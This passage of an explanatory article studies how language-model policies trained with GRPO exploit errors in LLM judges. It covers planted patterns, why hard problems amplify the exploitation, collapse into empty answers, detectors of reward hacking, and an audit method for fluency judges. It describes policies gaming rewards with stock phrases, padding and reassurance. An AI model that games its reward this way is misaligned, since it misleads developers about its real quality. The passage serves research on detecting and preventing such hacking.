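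The prediction covers only the first pattern. In some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one. Once most answers in a group contain the first pattern, an answer gains only if it scores higher than those answers, so the false-positive rate matters more.

### Why hard prompts made exploitation easier

For four of the seven judges, Lyu and colleagues trained the policy separately on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse.

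GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group, which helps explain this. In a group of eight, each accepted answer gets an advantage of 1.62 if the judge accepts two, but only 0.72 if it accepts five (using the sample standard deviation). Training therefore reinforces a wrongly accepted answer more strongly on a hard problem, where few of the other answers are rewarded.

On easy problems, an exploit may have no advantage over an average answer. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to easy problems, compared with 19% to 23% for hard ones. Pattern A from the example, with its 60% acceptance rate, would be accepted slightly less often than the average answer to an easy problem, but about three times as often as the average answer to a hard one.

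Zhou's results also suggest this, since the gap between pass rate and accuracy was largest when accuracy was low. But Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy sets also mixed problem sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. In writing, the comparable risk arises on tasks where honest attempts get low scores, such as putting a dense legal notice into very simple English. A stock phrase that the judge scores highly would give an output a larger advantage there than on an easy rewrite.

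### What planting the patterns leaves open

The untrained policy produced any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been under 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that was exploited first. In three control runs without planted patterns, no exploit became common.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them before reinforcement learning began. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained a planted pattern. In six later runs, they planted only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In all six, exposure correctly predicted which of the two patterns training would exploit.

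The experiments show which planted pattern training exploits, but not how often a policy would find such a pattern by itself. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy found a judge's error without help in 5 of 10 runs and mostly ended up giving empty answers, within about 170 steps.

The collapse can be very fast when the model already produces exploits often. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), one set of runs began with fine-tuned models that produced exploits in 56.2% of their test answers. Each run then trained with GRPO on only 320 sampled answers. Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs changed in the same direction.

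Newer judges may also be much harder to fool with patterns of this kind. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 35B accepted one of the 14 planted texts 84.7% of the time, but none of the others on more than about 3% of problems. Qwen3.8 27B accepted none of the 14 on more than 1.5%. These rates don't show how often the newer judges would accept Wang's fluent wrong solutions, which look like ordinary work.

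### Testing the judge while training runs

Because exposure comes from the starting policy, a developer also needs a check that runs during training. One option is to have the judge score reworded answers, as Dev and colleagues did when they tested judges' reliability. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a model that grades individual reasoning steps. Rewording the policy's answers removed 43% of the reward it had gained. If a score depends that heavily on exact phrasing, much of the improvement probably isn't real.

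The Evaluator Stress Test (2026) uses this idea to detect reward hacking. Its reported precision is 78.4% (the share of its alarms that were justified) and its recall is 81.7% (the share of hacking cases it caught). These figures come from reinforcement learning tasks such as Atari games and simulated robots, with 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts.

The precision and recall figures deserve some suspicion. An earlier version of the same work, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gave exactly the same figures for a different set of six detectors. In one place, that version also describes the 2,156 labelled episodes as free of hacking, which would make it impossible to calculate recall from them. One of the six detectors compares the reward with a measure of the true objective, which is usually unavailable for prose.

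Precision also falls when hacking is rare. If 30% of the test episodes contained hacking, the reported figures would imply a false alarm on about 10% of the clean episodes. If only 5% of the checkpoints in a real training run contained hacking, about 31% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. That is good enough to decide which outputs people should read, but not to stop a training run automatically.

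### Auditing a fluency judge

A developer applying the exposure method to fluency would first need a list of patterns that a judge might overrate. The earlier experiments suggest some, such as repetition, padding, needless reassurance, praise for the reader and stock openings. Each pattern needs a detector. A simple rule could detect repeated sentences, but detecting needless reassurance would probably require another model.

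The developer would then sample answers from the starting policy on the prompts planned for training. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 answers from each starting policy for each set of problems. In a sample of that size, a pattern found in 0.5% of answers should appear about 20 times.

A fluency judge usually gives a score instead of a verdict, so the false-positive rate needs a substitute. One possible substitute is the number of points the pattern adds to the judge's score, which a developer can measure by scoring the same texts with and without the pattern. People would also have to rate the same pairs, because a pattern that improves the text for readers deserves its extra points.

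With made-up figures, two patterns might compare like this:

| Pattern | Share of answers | Effect on judge's score | Effect on human score | Share × judge's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless reassurance | 10% | +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.050 |
| Repeated sentences | 0.1% | +2.0 | −3.0 | 0.002 |

The judge's error about repetition is far worse than its error about reassurance, but reassurance would probably spread first because the policy already produces it a hundred times as often. This prediction matches the over-polite conversations in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, although no study here has tested the adapted formula.

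Human ratings would be the main expense. If people mark each text as acceptable or not, a developer needs about 100 texts per pattern to estimate the acceptable share to within 10 percentage points. Ten patterns with two raters per text would take about 2,000 ratings. Detecting small differences on a rating scale would take more.

The list of patterns would also miss some errors. A rule can find repeated sentences, but not a fluent sentence that is false, like the one about the pharmacy, so a fluency audit also needs a separate check of meaning.

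The results would go out of date as the policy changed. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without a reference rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A developer would have to collect human ratings of the policy's latest outputs periodically during training, because ratings of its early outputs can make the judge look much safer than it has become.
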